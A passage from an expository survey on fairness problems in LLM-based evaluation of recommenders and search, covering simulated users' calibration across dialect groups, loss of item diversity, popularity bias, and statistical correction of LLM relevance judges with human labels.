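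In the real data, the levels had roughly equal weight and the simulated average was 50%, so the direction of the error can be worked out from the overall success rates. For AAVE speakers, overestimates contributed about 15 points of the error and underestimates about 5. For speakers of Standard American English, each contributed about 6. A company relying on the simulation would get the average success rate roughly right for Standard American English speakers but overestimate it by about 11 points for AAVE speakers.

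That is a serious failure of the evaluation, but it doesn't mean that the simulated customer behaved more like one group than the other. Every group was compared with the same simulated customer, so any difference between the groups' errors had to come from their own results. If the simulated customer had succeeded less often, averaging 40%, AAVE speakers might have had the smaller error without any change in how people behaved. To test whether the simulation imitates one group better, researchers would need to compare what the people and the model wrote.

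The choice of model to simulate the customer was also somewhat arbitrary. Across all 115 retail tasks, the agent's success rates with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5 as the customer were about 9 points apart. The rates with GPT-4o (67.8%) and Kimi-K2-Thinking (71.3%) fell between them. Results for the two Claude models had a standard deviation of about 3.4 points over three runs, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap between them. The gap is nearly as large as the one between the two US dialect groups.

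Selecting tasks by their simulated results also adds to the calibration error, because the hardest tasks were probably in part unlucky and the easiest in part lucky. Suppose the simulated customer were a perfect copy of real ones and the tasks' true success rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%. After *k* successes in five runs, the expected true rate is

$$E[p \mid k] = \frac{k+1}{7}$$

Tasks at the 0% level would then succeed 14% of the time with people, and tasks at the 100% level 86% of the time. The calibration error, averaged over the six levels, would be 8.6 points even with a perfect simulation. It would fall to about 5 points if more tasks had true rates near 0% or 100%.

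Much of the error of 11.7 for Standard American English speakers could therefore be an effect of selection, and using only three tasks at each level adds noise. The error of 20.3 for AAVE speakers is too large to dismiss this way. Selection also shifts the easy and hard levels in opposite directions by similar amounts, so it can't explain why most of the AAVE error was overestimation. New simulated runs of the same 18 tasks, used only for the comparison with people and not for sorting, would remove the selection effect.

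### Adding a persona to the simulated customer

Seshadri and colleagues also changed the simulated customer's prompt to see whether the match would improve. About 39% of the simulated customer's messages contained words such as "please" or "sorry", compared with 20% of people's, so one new prompt limited such words. That prompt lowered the calibration error by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers but raised it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. Eleven of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level, which the researchers take as a sign that the simulation is sensitive to its prompt.

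But with only five runs per task, many tasks would change level even if the prompt stayed the same. If true success rates are spread evenly, about 11 of the 18 tasks would be expected to change level after another five runs with the original prompt. The same number changed with the new prompt, so this result gives no evidence that the wording mattered. The researchers also sorted the tasks again after each change of prompt, so the changes in calibration error are hard to interpret for the same reason.

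Another prompt gave the customer a nationality through a name and a city, for example Ramesh from Mumbai. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants, barely changed for Nigerians and rose by 8.6 for Kenyans. Comparing the personas with real participants is more informative:

| Country | Success with persona | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| India | 55.6% | 46.2% |
| Kenya | 51.1% | 43.5% |
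| Nigeria | 47.8% | 43.7% |

The personas overestimated success in every country. Simulated success was 7.8 points higher for India than for Nigeria, compared with 2.5 points among people, but each simulated figure varied by 4 to 7 points between runs. Both differences could be noise, so the experiment doesn't establish that the personas reproduced real national differences or that they introduced false ones.

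A name is only one way to signal a persona. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six kinds of cue, including names and direct statements, in seven models on writing and advice tasks. The cues generally had similar effects, but the differences were large enough to change conclusions about bias. An audit that uses only names could therefore find no bias in a simulator that treats users differently when they state their background, or the reverse.

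A simulated user and a real one can behave differently for reasons other than a flawed simulation. *Verifiable User Simulation for Search and Recommendation Systems* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving a person and an agent the same persona and task, then considering several explanations for any mismatch. The agent may have departed from the persona, the persona or task may have been vague, the model's output may have varied by chance, or the person may have played the role in their own way.

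That last possibility applies to the retail study, where participants weren't returning their own skateboards. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They attributed 62.2% of the failures with people to the customer, compared with 40% in simulation. Some of those people may have misread or skipped part of an assigned task that they would have handled correctly with their own order. Success rates for real shoppers, and the gap between groups, could therefore differ from those in the study.

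## Loss of item diversity in simulated evaluation

Simulated users test a recommender only on the items they ask about, accept, or reject. If a thousand of them keep naming the same thirty films, the evaluation doesn't measure how well the recommender handles the rest of the catalogue or serves the people who would have wanted those other films.

Item diversity is how widely users' mentions are spread across a catalogue. Simulated users can reduce it by naming fewer distinct items than people do. They can also make less varied requests, for example by asking for a good thriller where people ask for films about rock climbing. Their opinions can be less varied too, for example if they praise the plot of everything they watch. A simulator can do well on one of these three kinds of variety and badly on another.

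### Measuring the spread of items

Counting distinct titles is a poor measure, because a population that names one film 97% of the time and three others 1% of the time has still named four films. Entropy takes the proportions into account. The formula is the one given earlier for opinions, with *p_i* now the share of mentions that go to item *i*. If the logarithms have base 2, an entropy of *H* is equivalent to

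$$N = 2^H$$

equally popular items. Four equally popular films have an entropy of 2 and an *N* of 4. The lopsided population has an entropy of 0.24, so its *N* is about 1.2.

High entropy doesn't show that a population has varied tastes. The entropy of all mentions has two parts:

$$H(\text{item}) = H(\text{item} \mid \text{user}) + I(\text{item};\text{user})$$

Item entropy is the sum of how unpredictable each user is, averaged over users, and how much knowing the user helps to predict the item. Suppose four people each talk about only one of four films, a different one for each person, while four simulated users each pick one of the films at random. Both groups have an entropy of 2 bits. But a recommender that learns individual tastes could be right every time with the people and only a quarter of the time with the simulated users, which is no better than showing everyone the same film.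 A developer could therefore match the human entropy with simulated users for whom personalisation is useless.

### Five tests of simulated film viewers

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Generative User Simulators for Conversational Recommendation*, by Yoon and colleagues, introduced the tests that several later papers reuse. It compared three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and text-davinci-003) with people on five tasks. The human data came from IMDB reviews, film requests on Reddit, MovieLens ratings and ReDial, a set of conversations in which one paid worker asks another for film suggestions.

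In the first task, the models named films to talk about. One prompt gave only a title and surname, such as Ms. Guzman, to suggest gender and ethnicity. Another gave part of a real person's history (ten reviewed films for IMDB, two mentioned films for ReDial, and one film and a time for Reddit). The number of prompts and the number of films per prompt matched the human data. The table shows the entropy of the film mentions, with *N* in brackets.

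| Who named the films | IMDB | Reddit | ReDial |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.61 (6,250) | 11.73 (3,400) | 9.71 (840) |
| GPT-3.5, name only | 4.79 (28) | 3.97 (16) | 4.00 (16) |
| GPT-4, name only | 5.29 (39) | 4.78 (27) | 4.18 (18) |
| text-davinci-003, name only | 6.42 (86) | 6.69 (103) | 6.66 (101) |
| GPT-3.5, history | 7.96 (249) | 7.14 (141) | 7.68 (205) |
| GPT-4, history | 8.59 (385) | 9.50 (720) | 9.03 (520) |
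| text-davinci-003, history | 10.79 (1,770) | 9.97 (1,000) | 8.63 (396) |

The paper doesn't state the base of its logarithms, but it must be 2, because the IMDB data cover 8,138 films and their entropy could not exceed 9.0 with natural logarithms.

The films people mentioned on Reddit were as varied as if their mentions had been spread evenly across 3,400 films. The equivalent figure for GPT-4 prompted with a surname was 27. A surname gives almost no information about taste, so the model had to produce nearly all the variety by chance. Prompts that included real people's film histories raised the figure to 720, but much of that variety came from the histories themselves. A developer who invents users for a new service has no such histories to use.

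The second task tested whether simulated users like the films that people like. Yoon and colleagues used 200 MovieLens films with at least 5,000 ratings each and 200 with 50 to 500 each. For each film, 100 simulated users answered yes or no to whether they had liked it, and the researchers correlated the share of yes answers with the film's average human rating. They then repeated the test after telling each simulated user, at random, that it was not picky, moderately picky or extremely picky.

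| Model | Often-rated films: name only | With pickiness | Less-rated films: name only | With pickiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4 | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| text-davinci-003 | Undefined | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.64 |

The undefined result arose because text-davinci-003 answered yes every time. Pickiness probably helped by making some simulated users say no, which let what the models had learned about a film's reputation affect the answers. But these correlations are between averages, so a simulator could score 1 even if all its users shared the majority's opinion of every film.

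In the third task, the models gave longer opinions of films, and the researchers used software to extract the aspects discussed (such as cast or plot) and the sentiment about each. The loss of diversity was much smaller here. People's opinions had an aspect entropy of 5.85, equivalent to about 58 equally common aspects, compared with 5.57, or about 48 aspects, for GPT-4. GPT-3.5's opinions had the equivalent of 29. The models differed more in sentiment entropy, which was 1.19 for people, 1.11 for GPT-4, 0.29 for GPT-3.5 and 0.18 for text-davinci-003, whose opinions were nearly all positive. Pickiness raised GPT-4's sentiment entropy to 1.34, further from the human figure, although Yoon and colleagues name this version as the closest to people overall.

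In the fourth task, the models wrote requests that had to include the same films as real Reddit requests and be about as long. People's requests varied more in meaning, scoring 0.391 on a measure of this variation, compared with 0.300 for GPT-4, the most varied model. For example, a person who mentioned *Taxi Driver* and *Joker* wanted films about extreme loneliness, while GPT-3.5 asked for a gripping psychological thriller. In short requests, people wrote "Movies about alcoholism" or "Space movies?", while GPT-3.5 wrote "Need movie recs!!". Changing the prompt made no significant difference.

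Generic requests make an evaluation easier for some systems than others. Hundreds of well-known films would satisfy a request for a gripping thriller, so a recommender that can recommend only famous films can do well. A request for a film about nihilism is a better test of how well a system recommends from the rest of the catalogue.

In the last task, feedback, the models received a real Reddit request with either a recommendation posted in reply or one taken from a different conversation. When asked to choose between the two, GPT-4 preferred the real reply 91% of the time, GPT-3.5 83% and text-davinci-003 81%, excluding the few cases where they chose neither. Adding the posters' explanations lowered text-davinci-003's figure to 66%, perhaps because the explanations made bad recommendations more persuasive too.

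Some of the errors could lower the scores of recommenders that find less obvious matches. For example, one person asked for films with a loner as the main character, and someone suggested *Nightcrawler*. GPT-3.5 rejected the suggestion because the film is about crime journalism, although its main character is a loner.

### Newer models and richer profiles

Nair and colleagues, discussed earlier, repeated most of these tasks with newer models. Item entropy was 10.07 for humans but only 6.60 for GPT-4 and 7.63 for Llama-3.3-70B. Rewriting Llama's prompts raised its entropy to 9.27. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones because they were calculated after grouping films by genre, era and region.

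The rewritten prompts achieved this partly by changing who the users were. One simulated user was originally a 60-year-old who liked a mix of films from 1988 to 2022. The new prompt described him as an enthusiast for international and independent cinema and required him to name lesser-known films from at least four continents, including one from before 1980. Such instructions can raise entropy by giving every user eclectic tastes, without making users differ from one another as real people do.

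The scoring prompt also pushed in this direction by penalising films on IMDB's Top 250 list and reserving the highest marks for an entropy of at least 20. Even with base-2 logarithms, that score would require more than a million equally common kinds of film, so the LLM that gave the marks can't have been measuring entropy in any normal sense.

A more detailed profile can widen the range of opinions a simulated user expresses while narrowing the range of films it mentions. In *SimInter*, Shahabi, Roshandel and colleagues (2026) had one LLM agent interview another that was playing a ReDial user. They added the attributes revealed in the interview, such as decision-making style, to the user's profile. A separate model removed answers that seemed invented or stereotyped. Gemini 2.5 Flash then played 100 users with and without the additions, in four conversations each.

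The average user's aspect entropy rose from 0.86 to 1.62, equivalent to going from about 2.4 equally common aspects to 5 (entropy is calculated with natural logarithms). The share of users who discussed at most one aspect fell from 41% to 5%. But item entropy fell from 2.41 to 2.03, and users repeated themselves more. One user, whose new profile mentioned relentless pacing, used the word "relentless" in three of its four conversations.

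The fall in item entropy isn't necessarily a loss of realism, because Shahabi and colleagues calculated it separately for each user, and people with definite tastes may well mention fewer films. There is no sign, though, that the simulated users became more distinct from one another, which could have led them to cover more of the catalogue as a group. Their overall distribution of films moved very slightly further from that of the real ReDial users.

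Chen and colleagues tested the diversity of their restaurant simulator, RecUserSim, by sentence length, richness of information and formality. Those measures can show that simulated users sound different, but users who sound different could still all want the same restaurant.

The best direct comparison of the topics that people and their simulated copies choose comes from a chatbot study, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026), in which 530 people from 52 countries talked to four language models and ranked them. GPT-4o then simulated each person from their demographics and their own descriptions of their values and of how an AI should behave. The simulated users' conversations were much more alike than people's, particularly on emotional wellbeing. Simulated users favoured general policy debates, such as universal basic income, and never raised some sensitive or recent subjects that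 people did, including abortion and immigration to the UK.

### Why simulated users converge

Famous items appear more often in the text that models learn from. *Bias and Unfairness in Information Retrieval Systems* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that LLM recommenders favour items that were popular in their pretraining text, as well as items popular in the data used to tune them. A simulated user may therefore keep naming films that are famous on the English-language web but that few people watch on the service being tested. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) examined LLMs' errors on Netflix data and also concluded that popularity bias persists.

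A lack of information about lesser-known films can't fully explain the loss of item diversity. In the yes-or-no test, GPT-4 with pickiness matched human opinion as well on less-rated films as on often-rated ones. It could therefore judge films it might seldom have named, at least among those with 50 or more ratings.

Another cause is that the most accurate guesses about individuals can together describe the population very poorly. Suppose 5% of people would name *Titanic* next and no other film would get more than 1%. The most accurate single prediction for each person is *Titanic*, but a population built from those predictions has an entropy of 0 because every simulated person names the same film. The history prompts made this problem more likely by asking the model which films a person would go on to mention.

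Models don't have to give their top answer every time, since developers can sample from the probabilities instead. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours likely answers:

$$p_T(i) = \frac{p(i)^{1/T}}{\sum_j p(j)^{1/T}}$$

If one film is four times as likely as another at a temperature of 1, it is 16 times as likely at 0.5 and twice as likely at 2. Yoon and colleagues kept the default temperatures, so their results don't show how much a higher temperature could widen the range of films. A higher temperature makes each simulated user's choices more random, but it doesn't give the users different tastes.

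The third cause is that one model stands in for the whole population. *AlignUSER* (2026) tested how accurately models generate users' actions. GPT-4.1 was correct 21.5% of the time with a persona and 22.1% without one, and removing the persona made no difference to Claude 3.7 or Llama 3.3 either. Personas helped the models somewhat with the type of action, but not with the exact action. AlignUSER itself reached 51.5%, so better simulation of individuals is possible, but this accuracy doesn't measure the diversity of a population.

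Using several models doesn't necessarily restore the variety of a human population. In *Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026), six models from four families answered 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries. Compared with real survey results, 58% of the variance in the models' errors was common to all six. If the errors had been independent and equally large, averaging the six models' answers would have left about 17% of the error variance. These were opinion surveys, so the figure for film tastes could be different.

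Instructions about behaviour can also make simulated users' tastes less distinct. Developers often give a simulated user an activity level that should affect only how long it browses. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users with higher activity levels also accepted items that didn't match their tastes, and that their satisfaction rose with the number of pages they viewed despite the mismatch.

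### How a narrow population could choose the wrong recommender

Suppose a service has 50 viewers with mainstream tastes and 50 who prefer little-known films. One recommender shows everyone the same five famous films. The other shows those films to the mainstream viewers and five little-known films to the rest. Each viewer likes four of the five films that suit their taste and one of the five that don't. The simulated users all have mainstream tastes, even those assigned a preference for little-known films, so they like four of the five famous films and one of the five little-known ones.

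| Average number of films liked | Same famous films for all | Personalised lists |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream viewers | 4 | 4 |
| Viewers with minority tastes | 1 | 4 |
| All real viewers | 2.5 | 4 |
| All simulated viewers | 4 | 2.5 |

The simulation reverses the verdict exactly, and the reversal doesn't depend on how large the minority is. Mainstream viewers get the same films from both systems, so the minority decides the comparison even if it is only 5% of the audience. What matters is how many of its simulated members keep their real tastes. If *m* is the minority's share of viewers and *f* is the fraction of its simulated members who keep those tastes, the personalised system's lead in the simulation is

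$$\text{lead} = 3m(2f-1)$$

The personalised system scores higher if *f* is above one half and lower if it is below. When the minority is small, the gap is small either way, so a developer might also dismiss a real advantage as noise.

In a conversational system, the simulated minority might never ask for little-known films. Both recommenders would then show famous ones, and the test would end in a tie. This error is harder to notice than a reversal because no simulated user is dissatisfied.

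No published experiment appears to show people preferring a recommender that serves minority tastes while simulated users prefer one based on popularity. PRISM-X shows that simulated users can rank systems in broadly the right order even when they are less varied than people. Their overall preferences among four chatbots correlated with people's at 0.98, and the order was the same. GPT-4o swapped the top two in another version of the test, but there it ranked transcripts of the real conversations, so narrow topics can't have caused the swap. People also had only a slight preference between those two. Simulated users predicted individuals' preferences poorly, picking the person's favourite in 32% of trials, compared with 25% expected by chance. However, all four were general-purpose chatbots, and none specialised in subjects that simulated users avoid.

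The closest test in recommendation is *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (Otero and Parapar, 2026), which used Llama 4 Scout to label films for 500 users. Offline evaluations usually treat a film as irrelevant if the user never rated it. Popular films have the most ratings, so this practice can favour recommenders that suggest them. Llama 4 Scout filled in the missing labels from the user's past ratings, a written summary of their tastes, or both.

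They then ranked the recommenders twice, by score and by the average popularity of the films they suggested, and calculated Kendall's tau between the two rankings. On MovieLens, the LLM's labels lowered tau by 0.20 to 0.21 when its input included both the ratings and the summary, and by 0.12 to 0.15 with the summary alone. With ratings alone, tau fell by about 0.08 for nDCG but rose slightly for average precision, another measure of ranking quality. (The paper reports evaluating 31 runs, but its changes in tau match the increments that 21 runs would produce.)

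Otero and Parapar suggest that past ratings include the names of famous films, which leads the model to favour more of them. That doesn't explain why the combined prompt, which also included the ratings, produced the largest fall. On Goodbooks, a collection limited to 10,000 well-known books, the LLM's labels raised tau by 0.02 to 0.18 for nDCG, but for average precision tau hardly changed or fell slightly.

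These results show that an LLM evaluator doesn't always favour popularity more than the method it replaces. Its judgments may still be no fairer, because meaningless labels could also weaken the link between score and popularity. Only the users' own opinions of the unrated films could show which recommenders should have moved up.

Current checks against real services would probably miss a reversal that affects a minority of customers. AlignUSER and *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) use the same kind of check as SimUSER, comparing simulated results with average page visits in 55 past A/B tests. The averages can match well even if the simulation is completely wrong about customers with unusual tastes. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) reports that its simulated rankings of recommenders stayed stable when the researchers changed the weights on different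 goals, but a simulated population with uniformly mainstream tastes could also produce stable rankings.

### Little-known providers and unusual rankers

Simulated users can disadvantage the makers of little-known items in two ways. They may reject the items, which at least leaves a record that someone can check, or they may never make a request that would bring the items up. Suppose 1% of real requests are for climbing documentaries, but only one in 10,000 simulated requests is. A sample of 1,000 real requests would include about ten for these films, while a simulated sample of the same size would have a 90% chance of including none. If it includes none, the developer learns nothing about how well the system serves people who want these films, and can remove whatever helped it find them without affecting the score.

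After release, that change would give the documentaries less exposure, so fewer people would watch and rate them. Later recommenders and simulators that learn from the service's logs would have even less evidence that anyone wants the documentaries.

This harms rankers that specialise in such items as well as the providers. Pooling caused a similar problem in search, where a system got no credit for relevant documents that no assessor had read. With simulated users, a ranker can miss out on credit even for items the users were shown. Simulated evaluation also gives developers little reason to build an unusual ranker, because the requests it handles better hardly ever occur in the test.

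Suppressing popular items would make the evaluation unfair in the opposite direction. Many people want famous films, and some want them because they are famous. *AgentCF++* (2025) argues that developers should explicitly model popularity's influence on users instead of only reducing it. A prompt that tells every simulated user to avoid blockbusters, like the rewritten prompts above, would favour a ranker that also avoids them. It could penalise another ranker for suggesting a popular film that the real viewer would have enjoyed.

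### Credit for generated answers

All these measures assume that each recommended item has an identifiable provider. That may not be true when a system writes an answer from several web pages or generates a new item such as a song. Dai and colleagues point out that a fair evaluation then has to trace credit back to the providers whose work the system used. If answer *a* receives attention *v_a*, and provider *p* deserves a share *c_ap* of the credit for it, the provider's total exposure is

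$$E_p = \sum_a v_a c_{ap}$$

Choosing the shares is difficult. Suppose an answer about repairing a bicycle cites a famous magazine but takes its most useful step from a small blog. Counting citations gives the magazine all the credit, while an equal split gives each source half. A third approach removes each source in turn and measures how much worse the answer becomes. But if both sources contain the useful step, removing either changes nothing, so neither gets any credit.

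Dai and colleagues list several tracing methods. One of them, MIN-K% Prob, tests whether a text was in a model's training data by checking the words to which the model gives the lowest probability. If even those words are fairly likely, the text may have been in the training data. But predictable writing can produce the same result, and a text's presence in the training data doesn't prove that it contributed to a particular answer.

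Influence functions address contribution more directly by estimating how an output would change if a training example had more or less weight. The calculation takes a lot of computation for large models and requires access to their internal values and training data, so outside auditors usually can't do it. A method that needs less computation compares numerical representations of the output and possible sources, and credits the most similar sources. It doesn't distinguish originals from copies, so a large site that rewrites a small blog's article could get the credit instead of the blog.

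Watermarks are hidden statistical patterns in a text that software may be able to detect in a model's output. They can give stronger evidence of origin, but only if someone added them before training. Paraphrasing may also weaken them. Small providers are probably the least likely to have added them.

Some researchers have also built LLM agents that use their general knowledge to divide credit for an answer among items. If those agents recognise famous sources more readily than obscure ones, the popularity bias that distorts simulated users' choices could also distort how much credit each source gets.

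## Detecting and correcting an unfair evaluator

An average score hides most of the errors described so far. Developers can find them by using human labels to break down the evaluator's mistakes by group, or by giving it inputs designed to expose a bias, which often requires no human labels. If the errors are uneven, developers may still be able to keep the evaluator and correct its average scores with a sample of human labels.

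### Counting errors by group

Suppose an LLM judge labels many thousands of items from two groups of providers, A and B. Human assessors then label a random sample of 200 items from each group without seeing the LLM's labels.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant according to the assessors | 110 | 110 |
| Relevant according to the LLM | 120 | 100 |
| Relevant items the LLM rejects | 15 | 25 |
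| Irrelevant items the LLM accepts | 25 | 15 |
| Matching labels | 160 | 160 |

The LLM rejects 23% of B's relevant items but only 14% of A's, even though it matches the assessors on 80% of items in both groups and kappa is almost the same (0.59 for A and 0.60 for B). An audit therefore has to report rejected relevant items and accepted irrelevant items separately for each group, because accuracy alone would not show this difference.

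This test treats the assessors' labels as correct, so it can't detect a bias that the assessors share with the LLM. It may also have too few labels for items that belong to more than one group. If only 20 of B's 200 items are in a minority language, changing two labels moves the error rate for those 20 items by ten percentage points.

An evaluator's bias against a group of users is harder to detect than its bias against a group of providers. A developer can usually find out who published a page, but an assessor's label doesn't show whether the page would have satisfied searchers from another group, so members of that group have to label it themselves.

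### Changing only the group signal

Developers can test an LLM judge with the paired design that Krieg and colleagues used on human assessors, in which the two items in a pair differ only in a group signal such as a name. Once people have checked that this difference doesn't affect relevance, the test needs no human labels.

Suppose a judge grades 500 pairs and gives B the lower grade in 28 and A the lower grade in 12. If the signal had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The total of 40 differing grades is weak evidence of an effect by itself, because a judge may also change its grade when it sees the same page twice. Having the judge grade one version twice shows how often that happens.

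The result of a bias test can depend heavily on the prompt. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, write about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations, using four kinds of prompt. They compared the rate of stereotyped words with a limit of 5%. The rate exceeded the limit for all four groups when the model continued a story, but for none when it wrote a personnel memo. Exceeding the limit for every group isn't unequal treatment, and with the four kinds of prompt combined, the groups differed by at most six percentage points on any measure. The experiment concerned generated text, but a relevance judge could also pass with one grading prompt and fail with another.

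A swapped name may signal age or social class as well as ethnicity, so the test may not isolate the intended group. Audits can also miss bias by discarding refusals. Vladimirova and colleagues cite research in which models refused requests about some groups more often than others. In search, if a judge refuses to grade a passage and the scoring program counts unlabelled passages as irrelevant, the refusal lowers the provider's score.

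Even a well-designed paired test detects only a judge's response to the signal it changes. For example, swapping names won't show that a judge misunderstands pages in a regional dialect, or that it underrates both versions equally because of their subject.

### Mapping disagreement

Developers can also give the same items to LLM judges from different model families and send the items the judges disagree on to people. This reduces the number of human labels needed, but it misses any errors that the judges share.

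*Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, published in January 2026, describes a method for finding the subjects on which LLM and human labels diverge. A model converts each query-document pair into a list of numbers, and pairs with similar meanings get similar numbers. A clustering program then groups the pairs without using the labels, and the researchers measure agreement between the LLM and the human assessors in each cluster. If one query's documents fall into several clusters and agreement is much higher in one cluster than in another, the method flags the query.

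The researchers tried this on the 2019 and 2020 passage contests with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B and Llama 3.1. They flagged a query when at least two judges had a large enough range of agreement. Many of the worst queries asked for definitions. For "Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation", the assessors had accepted passages about Medicare's coverage of breathing machines, but the judges rejected them. For "nonconformity in earth science", the judges rejected passages about geology, apparently because they took "nonconformity" in its social sense.

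Many of these errors were rejections of relevant passages, whereas most recent studies find that LLM judges are too generous. One reason for this difference may be that the method counts grades of 0 and 1 both as irrelevant, so raising a passage from 0 to 1 doesn't count as an error.

The method measures agreement with Gwet's AC1, which has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. For two labels, if *q* is the average share that the two evaluators mark relevant, then

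$$\mathrm{AC1} = \frac{p_o - 2q(1-q)}{1 - 2q(1-q)}$$

The researchers chose AC1 because kappa can fall towards zero when nearly all the documents in a cluster have the same label. But AC1 can stay high in such a cluster even when the LLM fails seriously. Suppose the assessor marks five of 100 documents relevant and the LLM marks five different ones. They agree that the other 90 are irrelevant, so AC1 is 0.89, although the LLM has missed every relevant document. Kappa is −0.05. If the five relevant documents all come from one small provider, kappa is better for detecting that the LLM has missed them.

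Small clusters can also produce false alarms. Suppose a query's documents fall into six clusters of ten, relevant and irrelevant labels are about equally common, and a judge is right 80% of the time in every cluster. Chance alone would produce an average range of about 0.64 between the highest and lowest AC1, and the method flags any range of 0.5 or more. Moving the errors at random between clusters and recalculating the range would show how many flags to expect by chance.

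Because the method clusters by meaning, it may also miss a judge that slightly underrates one provider on every subject. It also needs human labels to measure disagreement. The researchers suggest that ambiguous or definition-seeking queries could go straight to human assessors without this measurement, which would make the method cheaper to use on a new collection.

### Correcting an average with a labelled sample

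Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, uses a small set of human labels to correct the average of a much larger set of machine labels. For group *g*, the corrected average is

$$\hat{\mu}_g = \frac{1}{N_g}\sum_{i=1}^{N_g} f_i + \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{j=1}^{n_g}(h_j - f_j)$$

Here *f* is the LLM's label and *h* is the assessor's. The first term is the LLM's average label over all *N_g* items, and the second is the average of *h* − *f* over a random sample of *n_g* items. If the LLM rates a group's items too highly, the second term is negative and lowers the estimate.

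In the example, the LLM judges 60% of all items in A and 50% of all items in B to be relevant. The samples of 200 show that the LLM's figure is 5 points too high for A and 5 points too low for B, so the corrected figure is 55% for both groups. A single correction for both groups would have changed nothing, because the two errors average to zero.

The differences have a standard deviation of about 0.45, so the 95% margin of error for each group is 1.96 × 0.45/√200, or about 6 points. The margin for the gap between the groups is about 9 points, which is just enough to reject the LLM's 10-point gap but not to rule out a real gap of 5 points.

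The 400 human labels alone would have given a margin of about 7 points for each group. Because the LLM mislabels about a fifth of the items, adding its thousands of labels helps only as much as adding about 44 human labels per group. One refinement is to multiply the LLM's labels by a weight between 0 and 1 in both parts of the formula, so that a less accurate LLM has less influence on the estimate. The best weight here is about 0.6, which reduces the margin to 5.5 points and makes the LLM's labels as useful as about 110 more human labels per group.

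If the human assessors underrate B by 4 points, B's true figure is 59%, but the correction still gives 55%. More human labels would narrow the margin of error without removing this bias.

The correction also fails if the assessors see the LLM's answers first. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, call this the rubber-stamp effect and cite experiments in which people followed a model's answer even when it was clearly wrong. If this halved the measured differences in the example, the corrected figures would be 57.5% for A and 52.5% for B, leaving half of the false gap. Dietz and colleagues suggest planting wrong labels among the LLM's answers and rewarding assessors who find them.

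A correction measured on one collection may not work on another. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) compared nDCG@10 scores based on LLM labels with those based on existing human labels. On average, the scores based on LLM labels were 51% higher on FiQA (a collection of financial questions), 17% higher on Natural Questions, and almost the same on TREC-COVID.

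Some of this apparent inflation may come from gaps in the human labels. On another collection, FinRAGBench-V, the LLM's scores were 43% higher, but people had marked only about 1.1 documents per query as relevant, so the LLM was probably right about some of the other documents it accepted. Correcting its scores towards such sparse labels would penalise systems for finding documents that no assessor had read, which is the pooling problem. Assessors therefore need to label a fresh random sample that includes documents outside the original pool.

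How to divide those labels between groups depends on what the developer wants to know. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates that having people review fewer items where the LLM predicts human ratings well, and more where it predicts them poorly, can reduce the total number of human reviews. But the design that needs the fewest reviews to estimate an overall average may give an imprecise estimate for a small group. If B supplies 5% of the items, 400 labels spread in proportion would include 20 from B, and the margin of error for B would be about 20 points.

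LLM labels are cheap enough that evaluators can sample queries separately from many small segments. *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025) describes this design, which was impractical with human labels alone. It made it possible to detect effects about a tenth as large as those detectable before. However, each segment still needs some human labels, in case the LLM misjudges that segment's queries.

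### How well correction works in search

Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Confidence Intervals for Information Retrieval Evaluation Using Generative A.I.*, were the first to apply prediction-powered inference to retrieval. They used Flan-UL2, an older open model, to label results from BM25. On passages from the 2019 to 2022 contests, BM25's score was 8.25 with human labels and 12.93 with the LLM's. (The measure was DCG@10, the sum on the top line of nDCG, which can exceed 1.)

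Prediction-powered inference needed fewer than 20 human-labelled queries to produce intervals that contained the true score at least 95% of the time. The usual method, which resamples the human labels alone, needed at least 40. On Robust04, an older news collection, prediction-powered inference needed fewer than 40, and the usual method hadn't reliably reached 95% with 100. Each labelled query covers many documents, so the number of labels is much larger than the number of queries.

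On the contest passages, however, the intervals were wider than those from human labels alone, which partly explains why they contained the true score more often. A second method, conformal risk control, gave narrower intervals. It sets a low and a high estimate for each document's relevance, then adjusts both using labelled queries until the resulting range of scores is wide enough. The range can vary by query, so it can show where the LLM is least reliable. When Oosterhuis and colleagues corrupted the LLM's labels badly enough, both methods still met the 95% target, but their intervals became wider than those from human labels alone.

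Amazon used a correction of this kind to choose between search systems. *PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) describes a shopping application in India where many people mix Hindi and English in their queries. One proposed system, T1, had an LLM translate these queries into English and correct mistakes. Another, T2, also kept clothing terms such as "kurti" and used word-by-word rules for queries that the LLM hadn't processed. Experts spent two hours labelling results for 100 queries, and Claude 3 Sonnet labelled results for 8,400 more. The table gives precision for the top four results under the stricter definition of relevance, with all figures shifted to conceal Amazon's real ones.

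| Labels | Current system | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | 61.1% | 65.7% | 63.6% |
| LLM only | 82.0% | 84.0% | 84.3% |
| LLM corrected with human labels | 55.3% | 60.3% | 59.4% |

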